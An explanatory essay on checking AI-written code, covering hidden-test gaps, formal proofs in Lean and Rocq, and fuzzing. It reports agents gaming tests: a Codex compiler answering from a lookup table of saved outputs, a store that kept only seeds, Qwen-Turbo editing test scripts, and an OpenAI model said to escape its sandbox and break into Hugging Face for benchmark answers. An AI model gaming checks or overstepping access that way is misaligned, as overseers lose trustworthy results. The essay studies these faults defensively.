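A real agent doesn't make its attempts at random. Krentsel and colleagues point out that it learns more about what the tests reward from every error message and score. The messages also help it repair real faults, so withholding them all would be a mistake.

In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu describes an agent that spent a month speeding up a program that searches text for patterns. The agent had access to a public benchmark, and its optimisations worked much better on that benchmark than on other searches. After Luu warned it about a hidden benchmark, the agent made the optimisations more general, and performance on the hidden benchmark became acceptable.

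### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem with 30 tasks that each require a complete program. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel. The agent receives a written specification, starter code with unfinished functions, and visible tests that each exercise one feature.

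The hidden tests combine these features. For a database, separate visible tests check that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification says that people will use the features together, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests. The measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

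| Reference solution | Tasks | Average lines | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (under 10,000 lines) | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 102 | 96 |
| Medium (10,000 to 25,000) | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 80 | 209 |
| Long (over 25,000) | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 99 | 844 |

Zhao and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. A separate search program repeatedly prompted the agents for revisions and selected which version to develop further. Nearly all the agents finished with close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and hidden scores was about 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search program. Models that did better on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, tended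 to have smaller gaps, but even the strongest model scored lower on the hidden tests.

The gap also grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 points on the short tasks and 100 on the long ones, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. The gap's 90th percentile, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though the relationship is loose (R² = 0.21). The long tasks also have about as many visible tests as the short ones, so each test has to cover almost nine times as much code. A project that adds tests as it grows might see a smaller increase in the gap.

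The clearest case of gaming came from a task to write a C compiler. Codex first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it put the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and saved their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its new version calculated a fingerprint of the source code it received, looked this up in the table, and produced a program that printed the saved output. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program compared only visible scores, so it selected this version over the genuine compiler.

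### Gaming or failure to generalise

Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking. They argue that the hidden tests add no requirements, so a program that follows the specification should pass both sets. More revisions did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it, whereas they should have closed it if the agents had simply not finished. In an earlier experiment included with the paper, models tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The share of tasks where the code ran faster in an isolated test exceeded the share where the speed-up was real by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 after 100.

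An honest agent could also produce a gap. Suppose every feature passes its own test but works in only 90% of the situations where people need it. If the failures are independent, a test that combines four features passes 0.9^4 ≈ 66% of the time, 34 points below the 100% pass rate on the single-feature tests.

Most of the failures fit this description better than they fit the lookup table. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. One database, which they do not consider a case of deliberate hacking, passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. It handled joining and grouping in separate pieces of code, and the grouping code could not find columns that came from a join.

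Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision with a different test suite. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Neither set was used in the compiler's development, so the model could not have tailored it to the visible tests, but there was still a gap of 14.5 points. Most of the gap came from the compiler accepting invalid programs instead of reporting an error. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, because the suite used in development checked only valid programs. But 61 of the 299 hidden tests for this task check for such errors, while the visible ones test ordinary language features, so a compiler that handled every valid program correctly and rejected nothing would have a gap of about 20 points.

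The gap therefore measures how much the visible tests overstate the quality of a program, whatever the reason. A developer may not need to know the reason to decide whether to accept the program, but the remedy depends on it. A more capable model or a better design helps when the agent could not make the features work together, while tests the agent can't see are needed when it memorises answers.

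### Shortcuts in real repositories

In an existing repository, an agent may also be able to find the solution or change the tests. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, ran an automated review of a Qwen-Turbo model's attempts to fix real software issues. The model passed the tests in 60.0% of all attempts. These are the kinds of behaviour that the review found:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
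|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing code with the evaluator in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Changing the software that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for a fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving material from the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

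Most of these behaviours were associated with a lower pass rate than average. The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that its earlier protections, such as removing later changes from the project's history, worked. Another possible explanation is that the model took shortcuts mainly on tasks it was likely to fail anyway.

The team then trained a model with a monitor that penalised suspicious steps. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so anyone who looked only at the test results would have thought the monitor made the model worse. But the team used the same monitor to measure the results, so any shortcut it missed counted as a clean pass.

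Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, ran 873 passing attempts beside the correct fix. The attempts came from another coding model's training data, and all had code that differed from the correct fix. In 19.4% of them, the program behaved differently from the correct fix on a case that the issue described. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes and most of the other differences to be harmless. One wrong fix contained a special case for the exact path that the test checked.

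Rajan also asked models to write wrong fixes that pass the existing tests. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. A test suite that was adequate for last year's agent may therefore be too weak for a more capable one.

### The database that stored no values

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, November 2026) describes an agent that made a database about six times faster by no longer storing data. Lorica heard the story in a conference talk by the computer scientist Ion Stoica and linked to the September paper by Krentsel and colleagues. That paper cites an earlier one with several of the same authors, *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, May 2026), which gave the original account.

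Researchers had an agent build a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a key. After about twelve rounds without progress, the store became six times faster. It still passed its tests, which checked that every read returned the bytes last written. But the benchmark generated each value from its key and a small seed, so the store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on every read. In the paper's main workload, with 250 million values of 100 bytes, this would shrink the values from 25 GB to 4 GB. A human reviewer, surprised by the speed-up, read the code and discovered what the store was doing.

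The case is sometimes described as a failure of durability, which means keeping data through a crash or restart. In fact, the store never held the values at all, and it might even have passed a restart test if the seeds survived. No test had checked whether the store could return a value that it could not calculate for itself. Changing how the test chooses its values fixes this:

```python
value = make_value(key, seed)       # the store can recalculate this
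value = secrets.token_bytes(100)    # random bytes, which it has to keep
```

Krentsel and colleagues say that a requirement was also missing, since nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. This is debatable, because Liu and colleagues' example specification requires a read to return the last value written, and a store can do that for arbitrary values only if it keeps them. On that reading, the requirement existed but the tests covered only a special case of it.

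Liu and colleagues also use an auditing agent that looks for such shortcuts and writes tests to block them. On another workload, the keys were consecutive whole numbers, and the coding agent used them directly as positions in an array, which would fail with most real keys. A test with shuffled keys forced it to use a general method, which was 17% slower. But none of the finished stores reclaimed unused space, because they never filled up during the 30-second benchmark.

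Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in an AI-written database engine, which relied on the benchmark placing customer *k* in row *k* − 1.

### Protecting the tests

A developer can make the test files read-only for the agent, or have the merge check replace them with a protected copy before it runs them. The scripts and settings used to run the tests need the same protection, since Qwen-Turbo tampered with those more often than with expected results. Neither measure stops an agent from fitting its code to the tests, as Codex did with its lookup table without changing the tests, scripts or settings.

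A person should still review every change to a test. Searching the program for values copied from the tests also helps, as does reading the code behind any sudden improvement. New tests need checking too. When Rajan had a model write tests to block wrong fixes, 61.9% of the tests failed on the correct fix.

Asking the agent to review its own work is less reliable. In Zhao and colleagues' earlier experiment, models checked their work for signs of reward hacking whenever their score improved. The share of hacked results fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics tasks, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of optimisation problems.

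Visible tests that combine features can help an agent that is able to make the features work together but has had no reason to. When Zhao and colleagues added such tests, the gap on the SQL database fell from 35 to 9 points. That task has only 11 hidden tests, so the drop amounts to about three tests. The gap on the C compiler rose by 25 points, and the gap on several other tasks barely changed. No suite can cover every combination, because even 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

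Held-out tests can expose code that fits only the visible tests, as long as the agent cannot reach the held-out ones. Krentsel and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face to find the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark.

Held-out tests also lose value each time their results reach the agent. Suppose a program passes 20 new tests, drawn at random from the ways people will use it. A program that fails in 14% of uses would pass all 20 only about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), so the developer can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 14%.

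Suppose the program fails five of the tests, and the developer sends these failures to the agent. After the agent's changes, all 20 tests pass, but the calculation no longer applies because the agent edited the program to pass them. It may have fixed the underlying fault or only those five cases. Telling the agent only that the program failed still reveals something about the tests if the agent can keep submitting new versions until the result changes.

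It is therefore best to run held-out tests rarely, move any whose results the agent has seen into the visible suite, and write new ones to replace them. When the code must follow a general rule, a property-based test is an easy source of new tests. Even if the agent knows the rule, a new random seed generates inputs it has not seen. Both versions of the bill splitter would soon fail a test that the shares add up to the total, even if the agent had read that test.

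## A compression library proved correct and then fuzzed

A lookup table like version B of the bill splitter can pass a test suite, but no one could prove that it works for all bills. The compression library lean-zip shows how far proofs protect against incorrect code, because AI agents proved theorems about its code and an outsider then fuzzed it.

lean-zip is a version of zlib, a widely used C library, in the language Lean. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking proofs. Its chief architect, de Moura, in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how Claude did the conversion with minimal human guidance. It first wrote a readable implementation, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved theorems about it. A faster version, with a proof that it matches the first, was still in progress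 when de Moura wrote.

### How Lean checks a proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has survived an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer normally does this because there are too many steps for a person. This short Lean file reverses lists and proves two facts about the result:

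```lean
def rev : List α → List α
  | [] => []
  | x :: xs => rev xs ++ [x]

theorem rev_append (xs ys : List α) :
    rev (xs ++ ys) = rev ys ++ rev xs := by
  induction xs with
  | nil => simp [rev]
  | cons x xs ih => simp [rev, ih]

theorem rev_rev (xs : List α) : rev (rev xs) = xs := by
  induction xs with
  | nil => simp [rev]
  | cons x xs ih => simp [rev, rev_append, ih]
```

The definition is an ordinary program. The reverse of an empty list is empty, and to reverse a list that starts with `x`, the program reverses the rest and puts `x` at the end. In each theorem, the statement comes before `:=` and the proof comes after it. The second theorem is that reversing any list twice gives back the original.

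Its proof uses induction. It first covers the empty list, then assumes that the theorem holds for a list `xs` and shows that it also holds when `x` is added at the front:

rev (rev (x :: xs))

= rev (rev xs ++ [x]), by the definition

= rev [x] ++ rev (rev xs), by the first theorem

= [x] ++ xs, by the definition and the assumption

= x :: xs

Every list can be built from the empty list in this way, so these two cases cover all lists. The command `simp` searches for the proof steps and builds a complete proof, so no one has to write the steps out.

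Lean then passes this proof to the kernel, a small program that checks every step. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a value of that type, so the kernel is a type checker for a type system much richer than TypeScript's. De Moura says such a kernel has a few thousand lines of code. Mistakes by the AI model or by commands such as `simp` are harmless as long as the kernel rejects the resulting proofs. A reviewer therefore has to read the statement but can leave the proof to the kernel.

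### The round-trip theorem

The main theorem about lean-zip is that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. With shorter names, its statement is:

```lean
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Write *C* for compression, *D* for decompression and |*d*| for the number of bytes in *d*. Then

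*D*(*C*(*d*, *ℓ*)) = ok(*d*) for every *d* with |*d*| < 2^30 and every *ℓ* from 0 to 255

The level *ℓ* sets how much work the program does to make the data smaller. Decompression can also return an error, which the "ok" in the theorem rules out here.

The size condition limits the theorem to data under one gigabyte. De Moura calls this limit an artefact of how the AI constructed the proof. A Lean function normally needs a proof that it finishes, and one way to ensure that it does is to give it "fuel", a number of steps that counts down to zero. The AI chose a size limit for which the fuel was sufficient. In a June 2026 talk, the Lean project presented a version of the theorem in which the caller chooses the limit.

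The theorem does not require any compression. This pair of functions stores the data unchanged:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data
def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data
```

It satisfies the theorem at every size, and the proof is a single word, `rfl`, Lean's name for the rule that a thing equals itself. Similarly, a function that returns every list unchanged satisfies `rev_rev` but fails `rev_append`. The round-trip theorem also does not establish whether lean-zip can read files from other programs or what it does with damaged ones.

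Other theorems cover some of this gap. De Moura reports round-trip proofs for raw DEFLATE, the compressed format inside zlib files, and for gzip, which wraps the same format differently. The pair above would satisfy both of these. Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, adds that the proofs cover Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes, and CRC32, a checksum that reveals damaged data. Both are parts of the real formats. But neither author describes a theorem that compares the whole library with the written DEFLATE standard, so the main evidence for compatibility is the test suite that lean-zip passed. The pair above would fail any test that gave it a file compressed by zlib.

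Senjak (2018) went further in an earlier doctoral thesis by writing the DEFLATE standard itself as a formal definition in Coq, another proof assistant. Senjak also proved that a decompression algorithm reverses a compression algorithm. A decompressor that provably follows such a definition can read every valid file, whichever program made it. But no proof can establish that the definition matches the standard's English text, and Senjak relied on tests for that.

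### 105 million runs

In April 2026, Gopinathan gave lean-zip to a Claude agent and asked it to find faults. Gopinathan had first removed the optional links to the C version of zlib, and had also removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up early on code it believed to be correct. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including compression, decompression and the code that unpacks ZIP and tar archives. It also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib. Some copies of the program included extra checks that report memory errors even when the errors cause no crash.

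The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times, each averaging about 97 runs per second. They found no memory errors in the Lean code, but they did find two faults.

The first is a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs use for tasks such as reserving memory and reading files. To read *n* bytes from a file, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes, the first 24 for its own records. It calculates the sum in 64 bits, so for the largest possible *n* the result wraps around:

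24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which becomes 23

The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into that space. Blain and Noiseux's tool checks for this kind of wraparound, but here an attacker can choose *n*. A 156-byte ZIP file is enough, because lean-zip passes the file's compressed-size field to the runtime unchanged. The fault affected every version of Lean at the time. According to a comment on Hacker News, a Lean developer fixed it quickly.

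The second fault is in lean-zip's archive parser, which finds the files inside a ZIP archive. If the size field holds a smaller but still absurd number, such as several exabytes, the program tries to reserve that much memory and crashes. An attacker could use this to make the program unavailable to its users (denial of service). The standard `unzip` program first compares the field with the archive's actual size.

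Both attacks depend on the same missing comparison in lean-zip. If the library had made that comparison, neither file would have worked, but the runtime would still have been unsafe for other Lean programs.

Gopinathan calls the absence of memory errors in lean-zip's own code the remarkable result. It is good evidence for writing such code in Lean but weaker evidence for the proofs, because Lean normally requires either a proof that an array index is in range or a runtime check, which rules out most buffer overflows even in code with no theorems. The archive parser had no theorems, and the fuzzers found no memory error in its Lean code either. Because fuzzers look for crashes, the 105 million runs add little to what the theorem proves about the output.

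### What the proofs left out

The two faults show two different limits of a proof. Nobody had specified the archive parser, and the module that contains it had no theorems even in the original code. A developer can often find gaps like this by listing the modules without theorems, then focus tests and fuzzing on them. A module with theorems may still have gaps, as Philipp's SSH code did.

The runtime is part of the trusted base, along with the compiler, the operating system and the processor. The theorem about lean-zip is about functions as Lean's logic defines them, so proving more theorems about lean-zip would not reveal a fault in any of these components.

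Developers can change what they have to trust. The Lean project's talk describes SampCert, a library Amazon uses in a commercial service to protect privacy by adding random noise to data. Its developers bypass the Lean compiler with their own translation program, so they have to trust that program instead. A Hacker News commenter points to seL4, an operating system kernel whose developers verify the machine code, so they don't have to trust the compiler.

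Other commenters objected to Gopinathan's title because neither fault was in proved code. Gopinathan replied that users run the whole program and do not care which layer an attacker gets in through. The two sides agree on the facts, and the confusion comes from calling a program "proved correct", as the Lean project's talk does. The phrase "proved to restore any data under one gigabyte" would have made it clear that the proof did not cover the archive parser.

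The same pattern appeared earlier in CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of a program. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested it and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. As Gopinathan recounts, they found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages but did find some in its unverified front end, which reads the source code. This is stronger evidence for proofs than the lean-zip experiment because Csmith's users compile each program with several compilers and compare the results, which can reveal wrong output as well as crashes.

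### A false proof that the kernel accepted

The kernel is the most sensitive part of the trusted base, because a fault there can make a false theorem look proved. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. Mathematicians expect the conjecture to be true, meaning that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1.

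The file exploited a soundness bug, a fault that lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Three days later, Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False`, the statement that is never true. Any statement follows from `False`, including that a faulty program meets its specification.

The bug concerned inductive types, which programmers define by listing the ways to build a value. A tree, for example, might be a label together with a list of smaller trees. This is a nested type because the type being defined appears inside another type (the list). Lean's kernel creates an auxiliary type to handle it. If a parameter of the inner type did not appear in any of its fields, the auxiliary type omitted the parameter and the kernel never checked it. An invalid value in that position could then lead to a proof of `False`.

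Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report and released it the same day. They also added the exploit to their tests and made the kernel check such parameters more strictly. De Moura stresses that the error was in the program, not in Lean's underlying theory.

An honest user was unlikely to trigger the bug. The part of Lean that reads source files also checks the parameter, so the exploit had to use metaprogramming, in which code constructs a definition and sends it directly to the kernel. De Moura rejects the suggestion to restrict metaprogramming because an attacker could also alter Lean's compiled files or its memory. The kernel itself therefore has to reject invalid definitions, whatever software sends them.

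A coding agent can write such code, and the previous section described agents that take shortcuts when a task is hard. But Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that he has not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. Breitner develops Lean and would probably hear of such cases. For an existing library such as lean-zip, the developers can fix the problem by running the same proofs through the repaired kernel, which takes little human time.

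Faults outside the kernel can also make a false proof look valid. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in a low-level function that extracts parts of a text. The security company used the bug to make Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked.

### Rechecking with independent kernels

Lean can export a complete proof to a file, so a different program can check it in a separate process. That protects against code that tampers with Lean while it runs. If the other program is an independently written kernel, a false proof also has to pass the checks of two implementations.

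Kumar's file passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. nanoda checked the parameter that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug let this particular invalid value through. Its developer had already fixed the bug, so the current version rejected the file. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Another kernel, lean4lean, had the same fault as Lean's kernel because its author had copied Lean's method for handling inductive types.

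Later faults give a mixed picture:

| Fault in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (the Collatz file) | Rejected by the current version, accepted by an older one | Had the same fault |
| Further faults that a researcher at OpenAI found with an AI model | Rejected all of them | Not reported |
| A fault in recognising which values are propositions | Accepted the false proof | Probably not affected |

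The last row comes from release notes by Lean's developers. No kernel is reliable in every row, which is an argument for using several and keeping them up to date.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent kernels are worth the trouble. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case of one catching a soundness error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that the independent kernel nanoda rejected the faults found at OpenAI, which the main kernel had missed. However, researchers found those faults by looking for them, so there is still no example here of a second kernel exposing a false proof that people had relied on.

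Paulson's other argument is more persuasive. He would keep complicated features such as inductive types out of the kernel and derive them from a few simple principles, as Isabelle does. A mistake in the derivation then produces a failed proof instead of a false theorem. The Collatz bug was in the kind of code that this approach would move out of the kernel. Lean's developers are now simplifying their kernel, and Breitner has written a tool that constructs any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones.

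They are also proving theorems about the kernels themselves. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reported that work on verifying lean4lean had already exposed one soundness bug. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (October 2026) announced con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. Everything con-leche accepts can provably be interpreted in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of `False` unless set theory is contradictory. It checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds with eight threads.

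Trusting con-leche still requires trusting the official kernel, which checked the proof about it. Con-leche also runs on Lean's compiler and runtime, where Gopinathan found the buffer overflow. To guard against faults there, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof that exploits Lean's runtime would probably fail in con-ron, because the two kernels run on different software. The command `lake check --paranoid` now runs a project's proofs through con-leche, con-ron, nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel. De Moura says that this does not yet scale to the largest projects, which have more than ten million lines.

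### Hidden axioms

Even a perfect kernel accepts a proof that assumes its own conclusion, if the assumption appears as an axiom:

```lean
axiom trust_me : 2 + 2 = 5

theorem surprising : 2 + 2 = 5 := trust_me

#print axioms surprising
```

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The last line prints every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, so here it shows `trust_me`. It also shows `sorry`, a placeholder that lets a file compile with part of a proof missing. An agent that can't finish a proof might leave either one in the code, much as one of Philipp's agents told its verifier to assume the missing facts.

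Most Lean proofs depend on some or all of three standard axioms, so a merge check can allow those and reject any others. It should not require an exact list for each theorem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem that depends on two of the standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and all three in 4.36.0, although the file had not changed.

Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, compares these checks on seven small files. One is honest, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one calls 1 a prime number. Lean builds all seven without an error:

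| Trick | Files | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| An added axiom or a missing proof | 2 | Listing the axioms |
| Code that skips the kernel | 1 | Rechecking the finished proof |
| A misleading definition or type | 3 | Reading the statement and its definitions |

The three files in the last row also passed nanoda. Their proofs are valid, but the statements do not mean what they appear to mean.

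## Proofs that 123 open-source libraries do not crash

The proofs about lean-zip did not cover its archive parser or the runtime underneath it, and the fuzzers found a fault in each. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, worked with the start-up Theorem on proofs that cover more of the program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries. All were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software.

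### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A fuzz test is a short function that passes generated bytes to a library. One for a library that reads names from a file might look like this in C:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    read_name(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function with one input after another, and the expected outcome is always that the program finishes without crashing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic restated this outcome as a property of the compiled program. Write *M* for the program, *d* for the input and |*d*| for its size. Then the theorem is

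*M* exits normally on *d*, for every *d* with |*d*| < 64 MB

Exiting normally rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, while the number of times Gopinathan ran lean-zip, 105 million, has nine digits. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, and Rocq's kernel checked them much as Lean's kernel checks a Lean proof.

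The theorem is only as strong as the fuzz test. The agent's first `split_bill` loses a cent without crashing, so a C version of it would satisfy a plain no-crash theorem for any `n` of at least 1. But a fuzz test can also contain an assertion:

```c
assert(sum(shares, n) == total);
```

With this line, the program stops if it loses a cent, so the same theorem now implies that the shares add up. The theorem does not cover functions that no fuzz test calls. The project covered 239 entry points, about two per library.

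### Where a proof gets stuck

Suppose `read_name` expects the first byte to give the length of the name and the remaining bytes to contain it:

```c
void read_name(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char name[32];
    if (size < 1) return;
    size_t length = data[0];
    if (length > size - 1 || length > 32) return;
    memcpy(name, data + 1, length);
    name[length] = 0;      // marks the end of the text
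    puts(name);
}
```

To rule out memory errors, the prover has to show that every write stays inside the space reserved for it. The `memcpy` line copies at most 32 bytes into 32 bytes of space, so that step succeeds. The next line writes to position `length`, and the valid positions are 0 to 31. The prover therefore needs

`length` < 32

but the earlier check establishes only that `length` ≤ 32. The one remaining case is `length` = 32, and it gives an input that breaks the program: 33 bytes, of which the first is 32. Changing the check to `length > 31` repairs the fault, and the proof can continue.

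A fuzzer would soon find this example too, but a prover reaches the remaining case however rarely it occurs. Huang and colleagues pointed out that a stuck proof does not always mean the code has a fault, since the prover may only lack an intermediate fact. Constructing an input and running the code on it shows whether the fault is real.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that Claude found and repaired hundreds of faults this way, all of which fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML.

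Where Claude changed the code, the theorem applies to the changed version, and users are protected only once the maintainers adopt it. Somebody also has to review the changes, because a version of `read_name` that returned immediately for every input would be useless but easy to prove crash-free. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with specifications for those that Claude could not prove, so the 239 entry points are the successes among a larger number of attempts.

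### Proving the machine code

The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V, a family of processors. Claude reasoned about what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory, not about C code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives two reasons for working at this level in a similar project: nobody has to trust the compiler, and one method works for programs in many languages. The programs in Anthropic's project were also statically linked, meaning each file contains the library code it uses, so a fault like the one in Lean's runtime would have been in code the proof covers.

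The method has a precedent in seL4, the first operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code is correct. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced the extension of the RISC-V proof from the C source to the executable.

What people have to trust instead is a model of the machine. It can be wrong too: a project that proved the xv6 operating system found a fault in the formal description of RISC-V that it relied on. Anthropic's model also simplifies the environment:

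| Assumption | What the theorem leaves open |
|---|---|
| One thread | Faults that occur when two parts of a program run at once |
| Static linking | Programs that load libraries when they start |
| A fixed memory budget | Behaviour on a machine with less memory |
| A RISC-V processor | The same library compiled for another processor |

The last row affects the most people, because most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors. A fault in the C source would usually appear in both versions, so the proof is still good evidence about the x86 version. It does not cover errors introduced by the x86 compiler, or routines that a library includes only for x86. Leip reports a machine-checked proof for a complete x86 program, but describes x86 as notably harder to model.

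### A Python interpreter written by AI

People wrote most of the libraries in OSS-Fuzz, so those proofs are only indirect evidence about AI-written code. The project also produced an AI-written Rust interpreter for a subset of Python. OpenNET reports a proof that the interpreter follows the semantics of CPython, the standard Python interpreter. This is a much stronger property than not crashing, because it covers the results that Python programs produce when the interpreter runs them.

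The proof uses Verus, a verifier that checks Rust code against preconditions and postconditions. Integer division shows what it can catch. Python's `//` rounds down, so `-7 // 2` is −4. Rust's `/` rounds towards zero, which gives −3. An agent could easily use one for the other:

```rust
fn floor_div(a: i64, b: i64) -> i64 {
    a / b
}
```

For positive *b*, the right answer is the whole number *q* for which

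*q* × *b* ≤ *a* < *q* × *b* + *b*

With *a* = −7, *b* = 2 and *q* = −3, the first inequality becomes −6 ≤ −7, which is false, so the function cannot meet this postcondition. Replacing `a / b` with `a.div_euclid(b)` gives *q* = −4, which satisfies the postcondition.

Writing such postconditions for a whole language is harder. Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that Python has a reference manual but no precise definition, so in practice CPython's behavior defines the language. If the model that writes an interpreter also writes its specification, it can put the same misunderstanding into both, just as it can with code and tests.

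Comparing the interpreter with CPython guards against this, because it can reveal a difference that was already in the proof's specification, which the proof itself could not have found. OpenNET reports that the two gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. They differed on about 850, all because of known edge cases.

Secondary accounts describe a more direct comparison, in which the team planted seven faults in the interpreter. Random testing reportedly missed five, and the proof missed none. The result for random testing depends on how the team chose the faults and how long the tests ran, and both are unclear.

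Suppose a fault affects a fraction *r* of random programs. The chance that *N* programs all miss it is

(1 − *r*)^*N* ≈ e^(−*rN*)

This gives very different results for common and rare faults:

| Programs affected by the fault | Missed by 1.7 million programs | Missed by 17 million programs |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 | Almost never | Almost never |
| One in a million | 18% | Almost never |
| One in 10 million | 84% | 18% |
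| One in a billion | 99.8% | 98% |

The division fault would be in or above the first row, because dividing a negative number is common. A fault that occurs only for one particular 64-bit number would be far below the last row. A researcher could make random testing miss none of the seven faults, or all of them, by choosing faults that are triggered often or rarely. Jing and colleagues, for example, deliberately chose faults for PBT-Bench that simple random inputs rarely trigger. Seven faults taken from an agent's own discarded drafts would be better evidence about everyday use.

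Seven faults are also too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample of the faults that agents make, missing five of them would be compatible with a miss rate anywhere from 29% to 96%, and missing none would be compatible with a rate of up to 41%.

The proof caught all seven planted faults, and this result hardly depends on luck. If a fault makes the interpreter violate its specification, the theorem is false, and a sound verifier cannot accept any proof of it. The specification must therefore have covered the behaviour that each fault changed. That is an achievement, since for most of Philipp's collection the proofs ruled out only run-time errors. But the team planted all seven faults in the code, so the comparison did not test whether the specification itself was right.

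The comparison also lacks a false-alarm rate. Proofs often fail after a harmless change, for example when a programmer reorganises a loop and the old intermediate facts no longer fit. A fair test would mix harmless edits with the faulty ones and count how often the model could repair the proof. Without such a test, a rejected proof after an agent's edit is a reason to investigate, but we don't know how often investigating would reveal a fault.

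### Looking for faults by trying to prove there are none

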